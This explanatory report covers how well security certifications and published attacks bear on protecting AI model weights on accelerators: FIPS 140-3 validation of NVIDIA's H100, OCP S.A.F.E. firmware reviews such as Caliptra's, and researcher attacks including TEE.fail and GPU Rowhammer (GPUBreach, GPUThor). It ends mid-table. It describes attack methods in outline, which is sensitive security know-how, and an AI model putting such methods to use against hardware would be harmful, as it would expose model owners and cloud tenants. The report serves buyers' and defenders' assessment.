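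A public document called the security policy records the boundary and the exclusions. It also describes the approved mode, in which the module uses only algorithms that NIST has approved. The policy lists the module's services, such as encrypting data or erasing a key. A module may offer services outside the approved mode, but the validation doesn't cover them.

In the algorithm tests, which come next, a NIST server sends inputs to the module and compares its outputs with the correct answers. In one test of AES, the most widely used encryption algorithm, the module performs 100,000 encryptions in a chain, so a single error makes the final result wrong. The tests are good at catching design mistakes, but they would almost certainly miss a circuit that misbehaves for one secret key, because AES can have 2^256 possible keys.

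Keys must also be unpredictable. If a faulty generator could produce only 2^32 different keys (about 4.3 billion), an attacker who had recorded the encrypted traffic to a GPU could try them all on an ordinary computer within an hour, even if the AES circuit worked correctly. NIST therefore asks for separate evidence about the physical noise a module uses to generate random numbers. The laboratory analyses at least a million raw samples and estimates the min-entropy, H = −log₂(p), where p is the probability of the most likely value.

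Suppose each sample from the noise source is one bit and 75% of the samples are 1s. The min-entropy H is then −log₂(0.75), or about 0.415 bits per sample, so the module needs at least 617 independent samples to make a 256-bit key. The module must also detect if the source gets stuck while in use. A common rule raises an alarm after 1 + 20/H identical samples in a row, rounded up, which is 50 here. A healthy source would trigger it less than once in a million samples.

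Statistical tests alone can't show that noise is unpredictable, because the output of a fixed secret formula can also look random. The vendor also has to explain why the noise is physically unpredictable. This step can delay the rest of the validation. Geomys, which maintains a module for the Go programming language, had finished the algorithm and functional tests for one version but could not submit its report until NIST issued the certificate for the noise source.

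The module must also test itself. When it starts, it checks that nobody has altered its firmware, and before it first uses an algorithm, it solves a problem with a known answer. If a test fails, the module stops sending out data. These tests are meant to catch damaged circuits and corrupted files, so an attacker who exploits a bug in intact firmware won't trigger them.

FIPS 140-3 has four levels of physical security:

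| Level | What the module must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and seals or coatings that show traces of tampering |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure that is likely to break the module if someone removes it. If there is a door or cover, opening it must erase the keys |
| 4 | Detection of a break-in from any direction, followed by erasure of the keys, or for a single chip a coating that nobody can remove without serious damage. The module must also withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages |

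The laboratory grades eleven areas, including physical security, logins, key management and self-tests. A module's overall level is its lowest grade in any area that applies, so its physical protection can be better than the overall level suggests. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from the testing laboratory atsec, includes several Apple modules rated Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

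The laboratory then sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. After the laboratory pays a fee, reviewers read the report and send comments, which the laboratory and vendor answer. The U.S. and Canadian governments both sign the resulting certificate, but a consolidated certificate from NIST (2025) has a note that the certification mark does not imply endorsement of the product by either government.

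### The H100's certificate

Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, gives the H100's overall level as 2. It does not give the date, but certificate numbers run in order of issue. atsec dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August, so NIST almost certainly issued the H100's certificate between those dates.

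The announcement also omits the hardware and firmware versions, the approved mode, the services, the physical-security level and any exclusions, and refers readers to the security policy on NIST's website. The overall level is the lowest of the grades for the individual areas, so the H100's physical-security level must be at least 2.

Before relying on the certificate, a buyer should check the policy for the validated firmware version and for whether the GPU can run in approved mode and confidential mode at the same time. The validated firmware may not be the version the buyer runs, because the H100 was already on NIST's testing list in early 2024 and NVIDIA's August 2025 release set a minimum firmware version for confidential mode. The certificate applies to approved mode, but a customer who wants to keep weights secret from a cloud provider needs confidential mode.

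Level 2 physical security is also less useful in a rented server than in a customer's own office. It relies on someone inspecting seals and coatings for signs of tampering, but a remote customer can't inspect the card, and the technician who could may be the person who tampered with it.

The certificate came late in the product's life, about four years and four months after NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022. Nertney's first white paper on the H100's confidential mode, for early-access customers, is dated July 2023, three years before the validation. By the summer of 2026, NVIDIA had moved on to Blackwell and then to Rubin.

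Government reviewers caused only a small part of the delay. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, an archived copy of NIST's list of modules in laboratory testing, shows that the H100 was added on 22 February 2024, almost two years after the announcement. The GPU was still on that list in mid-October 2025. The government's review therefore took less than ten months.

The dates on these lists can mislead. In sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), from that October, the H100's entry date has changed to 25 August 2025, so anyone who saw only this copy would think testing had started 18 months later than it did. Similarly, Google's Inline Crypto Engine first appeared with a date of 30 November 2023, but the current list gives 25 February 2026 for a module of the same name.

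### The queue, Vera and other vendors

NIST's list of modules in laboratory testing had 226 entries on 28 November (NIST, 2026). NIST describes the list as a marketing service for vendors and has no detailed information about the modules on it. To be listed, a vendor needs only a contract with an accredited laboratory and a module and documents for the laboratory to test, so an entry is not evidence that the module has passed any tests.

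NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), which covers modules under government review, had 182 entries on 24 November. It had 281 in February, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 270 in sec-certs' copy from July.

Modules used to spend most of their time on the list waiting for review. Amazon's Nitro Card Security Engine, part of the hardware that runs its cloud servers, spent 377 days on the list before it reached the final stage in June 2026. By sec-certs' count, it waited 329 of those days for review, and the review and comments took the other 48. Sec-certs also records that Intel's FNIC module waited 250 of its 341 days.

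NVIDIA's Vera module moved much faster at first. It joined the list on 21 August 2026 and was under review 26 days later. It was still under review on 6 November, when sec-certs last recorded it on the list. It is not among the 174 entries that NIST displayed on 24 November. It may be one of another eight that NIST hid at the vendors' request or for other reasons, or NVIDIA may have received the certificate or withdrawn the module.

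Vera is the host processor in NVIDIA's Rubin platform, and the module is only Vera's security controller. A certificate for the module would not cover the Rubin GPUs, which sit beside Vera and hold the model weights. Neither of NIST's November lists shows a Blackwell or Rubin GPU.

Other vendors have mostly submitted the parts around their accelerators. The table combines NIST's two lists with the records from sec-certs and atsec.

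| Vendor | Module | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nitro Card Security Engine | Final stage of review, June 2026 |
| Amazon | Nitro Networking Cryptographic Module | On the testing list with a date of September 2025 |
| Google | Look-aside Cryptography and Compression Engine | One entry at the comment stage of review, another in laboratory testing |
| Microsoft | DPU FunOS Cryptolib | Under review since October 2026 |
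| AMD | Security processor in "Turin" server chips | Level 1 certificate, October 2025 |
| AMD | Versal ACAP, a reconfigurable chip | On the testing list with a date of August 2025 |
| HPE | iLO 8, a baseboard management controller | On the testing list with a date of October 2026 |

None of the displayed entries names a Google TPU, Amazon Trainium or AMD Instinct, which compete with NVIDIA's accelerators. A cloud customer could cite Amazon's modules as evidence about network encryption, for example, but not about what happens to weights on a Trainium chip.

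### How weights can leak from a validated module

FIPS 140-3 protects keys and the other secrets that the cryptography depends on. Once an accelerator has decrypted a model's weights, the standard treats them as ordinary data. It does not require that one tenant's data stay separate from another's.

The H100 keeps decrypted weights in its memory, behind a hardware firewall. If a flaw in the firewall let the host read that memory, an attacker could copy the weights without breaking any encryption. The AES circuits would still encrypt and decrypt correctly, and the validation certificate would still be accurate.

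A driver flaw could have the same effect. NVIDIA's driver runs on the host processor, so it lies outside a module consisting of a GPU. If the driver put unencrypted weights into the shared bounce buffer, no test of the GPU's cryptography would detect the mistake.

The standard also does not specify which data a product must encrypt. A laboratory can confirm that the H100's encryption works correctly, even though traffic between GPUs is unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode.

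Most of an accelerator is arithmetic units, memory controllers and links, which do no cryptography. Even if the H100's boundary encloses the whole chip, the algorithm tests exercise only a small part of it.

Corsec's announcement describes FIPS 140 as assurance of "security claims on any product containing cryptography", which is far too broad. It also says that the H100's confidential computing, its links between GPUs and its feature for dividing one GPU among several users let the chip "securely accelerate workloads". A buyer might conclude that the laboratory had tested all three. Certificate 5446 is good evidence that the module's approved cryptography works as specified, but the buyer needs other evidence for those features.

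### When the algorithm itself is weak

Validation also does not test whether the approved algorithms are secure. If mathematicians find a weakness in one of them, every module that implements it correctly has the same weakness.

SHA-1, an algorithm from a US government standard, turns a file into a short digital fingerprint. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. A module that computed SHA-1 correctly would have given both files that fingerprint, so a signature on one would also have been valid for the other.

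A module's security policy lists its approved algorithms, so a buyer can check whether a newly broken one is among them. The consequences would depend on what the accelerator uses the algorithm for. If it encrypts PCIe traffic, an attacker might be able to read model weights from recorded traffic. A weakness in the signatures used for attestation could let someone forge a GPU's reports without extracting a key from a chip.

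Some of these flaws would be much harder to fix than others. Vendors can often change the encryption on a connection with an update, and some already sign firmware with post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to resist quantum computers. But the code that checks the first signature at start-up is usually built permanently into the silicon, so the vendor might have to replace the chip if the flaw were there.

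## Independent reviews of data-centre firmware and hardware

FIPS 140-3 is mainly about cryptography, but an attacker can also take over a chip through an ordinary firmware bug, for example in the code that reads commands from the host. The Open Compute Project (OCP) runs the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, in which outside security firms look for such bugs in the source code. *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs and other accelerators among the devices the programme is meant for, along with processors, network controllers and storage devices.

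Microsoft and Google set up the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program with the Open Compute Project (OCP) in 2023. Until then, large cloud providers usually hired their own auditors to check a vendor's firmware. Bryankel (2023) explains in a Microsoft blog post, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, that the resulting assurance normally went only to the provider that arranged the audit, so vendors repeated similar audits for one customer after another. Under S.A.F.E., a vendor hires one approved reviewer and can share the result with everyone.

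### How a review proceeds

The reviewer starts with a threat model, which sets out what attackers might want from the device and how they could get it. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the security firm NCC Group, explains that the reviewer checks the vendor's threat model against the current design, or writes one if the vendor has none. The vendor supplies internal design documents, circuit diagrams and board layouts, and makes its engineers available for questions.

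The reviewers then read the source code and send the vendor a detailed report on the flaws they found and ways to fix them. After the vendor makes its fixes, the reviewers test again and update the report, which stays confidential.

The reviewer also writes a short report for publication if the vendor asks for one. *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, by IOActive, another approved reviewer, describes this report as a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the exact firmware by its digital fingerprint. The report gives the results after the retest and scores the severity of each finding, but omits details such as function names.

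When the vendor releases new firmware, the reviewer can limit the review to the changes and their effects on the rest of the code. IOActive expects this to take 75–90% less code review than the first assessment. From January 2027, the OCP will require reviewers to supplement their own work with AI-assisted review.

Reviews have three scopes, and each includes the ones before it. The last column of the table gives illustrations for an accelerator.

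| Scope | What reviewers look for | Possible flaw in an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws that let an attacker compromise a component | A malformed command from the host takes over the accelerator's firmware |
| 2 | Mistakes in how components interact and trust one another | A management processor on the chip can read a tenant's protected memory |
| 3 | Weaknesses to physical attack | Measurements of power use reveal the key that signs attestation reports |

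Scope 1 covers every interface an attacker can reach from outside the chip, including PCIe and debug ports, according to *Open Compute Project*, a page by Tetrel, a third reviewer. Scope 2 adds the boundaries inside the device. In one Scope 2 review, Kondziela and colleagues found an unclear boundary between a device's main system and a new isolated area, which would have allowed attacks from one on the other. In a Scope 3 review, NCC Group's testers disturbed a device's main chip to make it skip the firmware checks in secure boot. They showed in a short time that the attack was plausible.

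A customer who wants to protect model weights from a cloud administrator should look for a Scope 2 review, because IOActive places encrypted PCIe traffic and the isolation behind confidential computing in that scope. The customer should also check which parts of the chip the review covered, because an accelerator vendor could have parts reviewed at different scopes and advertise the higher one. In IOActive's example, a processor's root of trust gets a Scope 3 review while its main cores get only Scope 2.

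### What "approved" means

A Common Criteria laboratory fails a product if an attack within the claimed grade succeeds. A S.A.F.E. reviewer reports the flaws without a pass or fail verdict and leaves readers to decide whether they can accept them. The reviewer can, however, refuse to issue a short report if the vendor withheld information needed for the review.

The OCP nevertheless calls a device "approved" and lets the vendor use a logo once it has received a report, even if the report describes serious flaws that the vendor knows about and hasn't fixed. Kondziela and colleagues recommend that a vendor in this position publish the report to control how the news comes out. IOActive adds to the confusion by offering, in *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E*, to help customers achieve "OCP S.A.F.E. certification".

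The reviews are detailed even though they have no pass mark. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators need source code only from EAL4 upwards, but S.A.F.E. reviewers read it even at Scope 1. They also read the permanent start-up code and the firmware that runs after it. NVIDIA left this kind of code outside the certification boundary for its vehicle hypervisor, so a Scope 1 review could give a car maker some of the evidence that the certificate lacks.

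### What selective publication does to the evidence

Only the vendor can decide whether to publish a review. It can wait until it has fixed the flaws, share the findings with selected customers under a confidentiality agreement, or publish nothing. The public reports are therefore not a representative sample of all reviews.

Suppose reviewers examine 100 devices and 40 still have a serious flaw after the retest. If vendors publish reports for 90% of the 60 sound devices and 10% of the 40 flawed ones, the public record will cover 54 sound devices and 4 flawed ones. A buyer who read all 58 reports would conclude that about 7% of reviewed devices have a serious flaw, when the true figure is 40%.

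Each published report is still good evidence about the firmware it names, but the public reports can mislead a buyer who uses them to judge the industry or to guess at the quality of a device that has no report.

A missing report is stronger evidence of serious flaws when reviews are common. If another 900 devices have never been reviewed, and 40% of those have serious flaws too, then 942 devices have no public report and 42% of them are flawed, so a missing report is almost no evidence of a flaw. But if every device on the market had been reviewed, only 42 would have no public report, and 36 of those (86%) would be flawed. Buyers would then have good reason to avoid a device whose vendor had not published a report.

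Selective publication may also lead to fixes for flaws that nobody would otherwise have found, because a vendor that knows it can withhold bad results has less to fear from a review. But a short, clean report doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers found before the vendor fixed them, and a large number would suggest that others remain.

Large buyers can insist on reviews. According to IOActive, Microsoft has required a Scope 1 review at least every 12 months since 20 October 2025 for most third-party firmware that it signs to run at start-up. This firmware includes option ROMs, which are small programs on add-in cards that the host runs at start-up. A GPU vendor that wanted Microsoft to sign an option ROM would need a review of it, but that review might not cover the firmware inside the GPU.

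### The requirements in S.O.L.I.D.

At first, S.A.F.E. did not specify what security features a device should have. A reviewer might find no bugs in an accelerator even though it had no protection against rollback to old firmware, and each buyer had to decide whether that was acceptable. In January 2026 the OCP published version 1.0 of S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a set of minimum requirements.

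Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* summarises them in an article that also promotes a review service from the testing company Keysight. All devices share a baseline that includes firmware, cryptography and PCIe. Accelerators must also meet the requirements for system memory and the root of trust. The main technical ones are:

| Feature | Requirement |
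|---|---|
| Root of trust | Protections against side-channel attacks and fault injection, in which an attacker deliberately causes errors in the chip |
| Measured firmware | The root of trust takes a fingerprint of the firmware, and the device reports it through SPDM 1.5 or later, a standard protocol |
| Rollback protection | The device refuses older firmware |
| Post-quantum signatures | The vendor signs production firmware with a post-quantum algorithm |
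| Memory encryption | System memory supports encryption in hardware |

A standalone accelerator must also meet the "platform" requirements, which call for a dedicated root of trust, preferably the open design Caliptra.

The requirement to encrypt "system memory" may not protect model weights. The article's two examples, Intel TME and AMD TSME, are host-processor features that encrypt the server's main memory. A buyer would need to check whether the term also covers the accelerator's own memory, which holds the weights.

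Vendors declare for themselves whether they meet S.O.L.I.D., and Tetrel checks these declarations during its S.A.F.E. reviews. If a device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure and explains why. For an accelerator with unencrypted memory, a reviewer might argue that an attacker would have to cut open the package. The package could be a reasonable defence against a technician with an hour in the server room, but not against a thief who can take the card home and work on it for longer.

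The requirements leave reviewers considerable room for judgment. Semiconductor Engineering quotes a description of them as "practical and understandable, rather than definite specifications". Two reviewers could therefore accept different justifications for the same gap.

IOActive lists gaps in the confidential long report, so buyers may not see them or the excuse for them. This weakens the article's argument that public requirements and public reports together will make security visible. A buyer who sees no problems in the short report should still ask the vendor for the list of gaps. IOActive calls the requirements "OCP S.A.F.E. Product Requirements", which is probably another name for S.O.L.I.D.

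### The review of Caliptra

Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. Caliptra gives a chip its identity, checks the first firmware and signs attestation evidence. Its code is open and NCC Group's full report on it is public, so outsiders can see a S.A.F.E. review in much more detail than a short report would allow.

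Microsoft commissioned a security review of Caliptra. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) gives the version reviewed as 0.9. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review in August and September 2023. They examined the permanent start-up code, the first program it loads, and the firmware that serves the rest of the chip. The hardware design was outside the scope, although the reviewers consulted it when needed.

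| Severity | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | |
| High | 2 | A malicious component could get altered firmware past the check at start-up |
| Medium | 5 | Differences in timing could reveal secret identifiers |
| Low | 6 | Some important functions had no protection against fault injection |
| Informational | 13 | Some tools used to build and test the code relied on outdated libraries |

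The start-up flaw involved a circuit that computes digital fingerprints. Caliptra shares this circuit with the rest of the chip, and a lock is meant to let only one of them use it at a time. But Caliptra checked the lock in a way that left a brief gap, and it could read the circuit's result even while another component held the lock. A malicious component could exploit this to make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image but load and run a malicious one. An attacker who had taken over another processor on an accelerator could have used the flaw to take over the accelerator's root of trust as well.

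This flaw was in the permanent start-up code, so finding it early was important. CHIPS Alliance (2024), which hosts Caliptra, dates version 1.0 of the specification to March 2024, five months after the fix.

The other high-severity flaw affected attestation. Caliptra keeps a tree of records about the software on the chip and derives signing keys from them. An attacker could change one branch's key by adding another branch to the tree. A customer could then receive a certificate for one key and a report signed with another.

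NCC Group checked the fixes in the week of 9 October and found one more flaw, in the defences against fault injection. The code read an important value twice to detect corruption of either reading. But the second reading always came a fixed time after the first, so an attacker who could corrupt one could easily time an attack on both. The Caliptra team added a delay and another comparison.

The report's summary says the team had fixed every finding by 13 October, but the detailed table marks one informational finding, about identifiers that do not change after an error, as "Risk Accepted". Although the difference is minor, someone who reads only the summary would miss it.

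The review did not cover everything within its scope. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks in sections marked "unsafe", and Caliptra had hundreds of these. The reviewers did not have time to read them all, so they concentrated on the ones that outsiders could reach. They found only one memory-corruption bug, of low severity. After they delivered their first draft, Google proposed defences against fault injection for more functions, which suggests that the draft had not listed every weak point.

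Kisliakov and colleagues also doubted that software could ever stop fault injection. Random delays make an attack less reliable, but a thief who has the chip can keep trying. If the delays cut the chance of success from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a thief who tried once a second would need about three hours on average to succeed, instead of about two minutes. The reviewers recommended sensors in the silicon that detect abnormal voltages or timing.

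Another weakness was that Caliptra 0.9 relied on a different component on the chip to load its firmware at startup. Caliptra could check the firmware but had no reliable way to check the component that loaded it, so a customer who trusted Caliptra's reports was also trusting that component. The reviewers urged the project to let Caliptra load its own firmware from storage.

NCC Group's review predates version 2.0 of the specification, which CHIPS Alliance published in July 2025 with major changes. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists the hardware design among the parts of Caliptra that have had a S.A.F.E. audit, which implies further reviews after NCC Group's. A chipmaker can also make mistakes when it connects Caliptra to the rest of its chip. Tetrel and IOActive offer a separate audit for vendors who want to use the Caliptra trademark, and accelerator buyers should ask for that audit as well as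 the review of the shared code.

### The assessment of PUFrt

NCC Group read Caliptra's code but did not physically attack a chip. A Scope 3 review should cover physical attacks. PUFsecurity, a Taiwanese supplier of chip designs, had a Scope 3 review of its product PUFrt in 2026. PUFrt creates the secret from which Caliptra derives a chip's identity, and an attacker who extracted that secret could impersonate the chip. PUFrt also stores data permanently on the chip and supplies random numbers.

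PUFsecurity (2026) announced on 19 October that PUFrt had received "OCP S.A.F.E. approval" after an assessment of its resistance to fault injection and side-channel attacks. The announcement omits the reviewer's name, the version of PUFrt and any findings. Since S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, the word "approval" is not evidence that PUFrt resisted the attacks.

PUFsecurity says that the OCP Marketplace lists PUFrt, a design that different companies build into different chips. A chip designer considering PUFrt should check the short report for flaws that remain open. IOActive explains that reviewers score hardware findings with JIL, a points system similar to the one in the Common Criteria. The designer should also find out which physical chip the reviewers attacked, because the signals that leak from a chip depend partly on how a factory makes it. A good result on one chip might not hold for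 an accelerator made by another process.

### Published reviews of AI accelerators

Web searches in early December 2026 found one AI accelerator connected to a S.A.F.E. report, AMD's Instinct MI300X. In an October 2023 post, Bryankel described AMD as one of the first companies to "prototype" publishing a short report and named the MI300X as the product. The post gives no firmware version, scope or findings, and "prototype" leaves it unclear whether AMD published a final version.

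The other public reports found in the same searches cover components that could be used around or inside an accelerator. AMI, which supplies firmware to server makers, links to reports on two of its products (AMI, 2025), and IOActive links to one on an SK hynix storage drive.

| Vendor | Product | Version and scope | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Instinct MI300X accelerator | Not stated | October 2023 (announcement) |
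| SK hynix | PE9010 storage drive | 4109CA30 in the file name, apparently the firmware version. Scope not stated | 2023 |
| Caliptra project | Root of trust | Version 0.9, start-up code and firmware | October 2023 |
| AMI | Aptio Community Edition, start-up firmware for servers with AMD "Genoa" processors | Not stated | October 2024 |
| AMI | MegaRAC Community Edition, firmware for baseboard management controllers | Not stated | December 2024 |
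| PUFsecurity | PUFrt | Version not stated, Scope 3 | October 2026 (announcement) |

This table is not a complete count of published reviews. The reports are in a public GitHub repository, and Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E* says they are also available beside approved devices on the project's marketplace. The repository or the marketplace could include reviews that accelerator vendors never advertised.

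A buyer should therefore search both places for the exact product and compare the firmware fingerprint in the report with the one on the machine. A 2023 report on the MI300X's firmware would be weak evidence about an MI300X that has had three years of updates. AMI's reports cover its open-source Community Editions, so the reviewers did not examine features that a server maker adds to MegaRAC.

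## What researchers found when they tested accelerator protections

Published S.A.F.E. reports contain little about accelerators, so most of the public evidence comes from researchers who bought or rented the hardware and attacked it. A successful attack breaks the vendor's claim if it lets an attacker the vendor promised to stop obtain or alter something the vendor promised to protect. It lies outside the claim if the vendor excluded that kind of attack or made no promise about it. It breaks an assumption if it defeats something else the claim relies on, such as the host processor's isolation. The customer can then lose the model weights even if the vendor's claim is true.

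### The H100 in confidential mode

Gu and colleagues presented their study of the H100 at the MLSys conference in 2026. The table gives their results for the six routes data takes between the GPU and a protected virtual machine on an AMD host.

| Route | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Headers are readable and queue positions can be changed. Contents are encrypted |
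| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents are encrypted, but the time taken gives a clue to the size |
| Reports of memory errors | The host can see when a new error occurs, but not what it is |
| Memory that the host and GPU share | One channel's queue and completion signals are unprotected. Its commands are signed |
| Orders to wipe memory | Orders are readable but signed. Completion signals can be changed |
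| CUDA, which carries weights and prompts | Unknown, because the code is closed |

The team did not recover weights or prompts by any route, and some of the leaks are small. The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An operator could therefore use timing to tell a large transfer from a small one, but not to read the data.

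The queue positions are more serious because they determine which command the GPU handles next, and the host can change them. Gu and colleagues think an attacker could use this to repeat, skip or reorder commands, although they do not report an attack that changed a model's output. Since NVIDIA aims to stop the host from altering a tenant's code and data, such an attack would contradict its security claim.

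The researchers recommended encrypting the headers as well as the contents, and making transfers take the same time regardless of size. Their paper includes no reply from NVIDIA, but they noticed that newer drivers reserve two keys for wiping memory, whereas an older design reused a key from another task. One of the new keys signs the commands to wipe memory. The other is unused, and the researchers guess that NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt those commands.

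In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the Athens security firm CENSUS examined whether a customer can verify the host processor and the GPU together. It rented H100s with Intel processors through a private preview on Google Cloud. It then wrote software that checked Intel's attestation first, then NVIDIA's, and uploaded work only if both passed. Attestation and isolation generally worked as intended.

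The problems were in code that customers could not check. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's report-signing program from its public source code and got the same fingerprint as the version Intel ships. It had no way to do this for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines, and Google did not publish the source code of the firmware that starts each virtual machine. Customers can confirm that the module and firmware have the expected fingerprints, but they have to trust Intel and Google about what the code does.

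CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere while the host and GPU set up their encryption keys, and the GPU's report would still look normal. The customer has to check the driver separately, through the host processor's attestation.

Some features did not work. Intel's service for checking both devices at once was incompatible with Google Cloud, so CENSUS combined the two checks by hand. CENSUS could not divide the H100 among several tenants and never found out why. It found and reported a bug in Intel's checking service. CENSUS sent the first version of its report to Google and Intel for comments on 16 April 2025. The second version, nine days later, corrects typos and adds a note about the combined service, but contains no response from either company.

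### Attacks on the host processor

NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on Intel's or AMD's protections, and researchers have defeated both. In 2025 a team disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires opening the server (*TEE.fail: Breaking Trusted Execution Environments via DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, listed in *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the attackers recorded encrypted memory traffic with an interposer, the kind of circuit board in the earlier scoring example. Until the key changes, Intel's and AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted data, so someone who watches for repeats can work out secrets without breaking the encryption algorithm.

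*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered an Intel processor's entire provisioning certification key. On AMD's processors, TEE.fail bypassed a feature meant to hide encrypted memory from attackers.

The Intel key is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. About six months before TEE.fail, CENSUS pointed out that anyone with this private key could sign a tampered report that would pass every check. CENSUS had Intel itself in mind and considered such abuse unlikely. TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access to one suitable server could also forge such a report. A customer who accepted it might send the decryption key for a model's weights to an unprotected machine, even though every H100 worked as NVIDIA claimed.

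A complete fix would need new encryption hardware inside the processor. *TEE Anchor* notes that an older Intel design for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The paper considers a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that AMD has introduced defences against some attacks on memory.

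That paper's own attack uses only software to extract a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor derives the key that signs its attestation reports from this secret. The researchers first got their own code running on the processor's security controller, then exploited a flaw in the circuit that guards its permanent secrets. A locked rack would be a good defence against TEE.fail but would not stop this attack, which needs no equipment inside the server. The result applies to Milan, not to the newer AMD processors in Gu and colleagues' server.

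### Workstation GPUs

Researchers at the University of Toronto have attacked the memory of NVIDIA's workstation GPUs with a method called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in closely packed rows. If a program reads some rows often enough, charge can leak from a neighbouring row and flip bits there, even if the program has no permission to access that row.

Researchers' attacks have become much stronger in little more than a year. The table gives results for the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

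| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Error correction during the attack | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Off | Made another user's AI model less accurate |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Off | Read and changed all GPU memory, then took control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 (measured with error correction off) | On | Took control of the host |

*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate NVIDIA GPU, rather than one built into another processor. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA responded by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so memory can repair small errors.

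*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that, with ECC off, an ordinary program could use a few bit flips to corrupt the tables that control which memory it may use, and so gain access to everything on the card. The researchers copied secret encryption keys and a language model's weights. They also took over the host, even though it used an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.

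Lin and colleagues found that two cloud companies switched ECC off by default on some cards. ECC can slow a card by up to 10% and take up about 6% of its memory. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid them a $600 reward.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) attacked ECC, the recommended defence. On these cards, ECC appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes. It can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but if three are flipped, it may change the block to a wrong value without raising an alarm.

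This defence works well only while flips are rare. On an A5000, a related card, the team flipped about 94,400 bits in a part of the memory with 16.8 million blocks. They counted 306 blocks with two flips, compared with about 265 pairs expected if the flips had fallen at random (94,400² / (2 × 16.8 million)). The expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so at GPUHammer's rate an attacker would have to search about half a million gigabytes to find one block with two flips.

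With ECC on, the A6000 had an error it could not correct about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. Within 18 hours the card had marked itself as defective, which would entitle its owner to a replacement. After four days of preparation, the team could also take over the host in a few minutes.

The research paper demonstrates the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says it worked that way on four models. The researchers tested the other three cards in the cloud, where the provider did not let them enable ECC.

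Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until 25 August to publish. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, NVIDIA now advises owners to use ECC and an IOMMU together, and to choose data-centre products if they need higher assurance. It says a driver update alone will not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. That holds for the double-flip attack, which needed the IOMMU off. But the researchers also found one triple flip that ECC failed to catch, and they used it to take over the host with the IOMMU on.

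The evidence on data-centre models is more reassuring but thin. The GPUThor team found no bit flips on the A10, L4 or L40 server cards, or on the A30. The A30 was the only card they tested that has high-bandwidth memory, the type used in the H100. They searched one gigabyte of memory on each card and did not test an H100. The cards they tested could be immune, or they could need a different attack. *GPUBreach* gives a reason for caution about the L4, because the part of its attack that takes over the host also worked on that card when the researchers simulated flips.

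TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. This should help, but similar correction has already failed against Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory. The GPUBreach researchers list as "Unknown" whether their attack could work against a GPU in confidential mode.

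### Which claims the results affect

| Result | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Data-centre hardware** | | |
| H100 exposes command headers and queue positions | Breaks a broad claim | The host can learn and change something, but the contents stay secret |
| H100 transfer times reveal size | Outside the claim | NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes side channels |
| H100 attestation omits the driver | Outside the claim | The GPU's report vouches only for its own firmware and settings |
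| TEE.fail and the attack on EPYC Milan | Break an assumption | Customers rely on the host processor to sign honest reports |
| **Workstation GPUs** | | |
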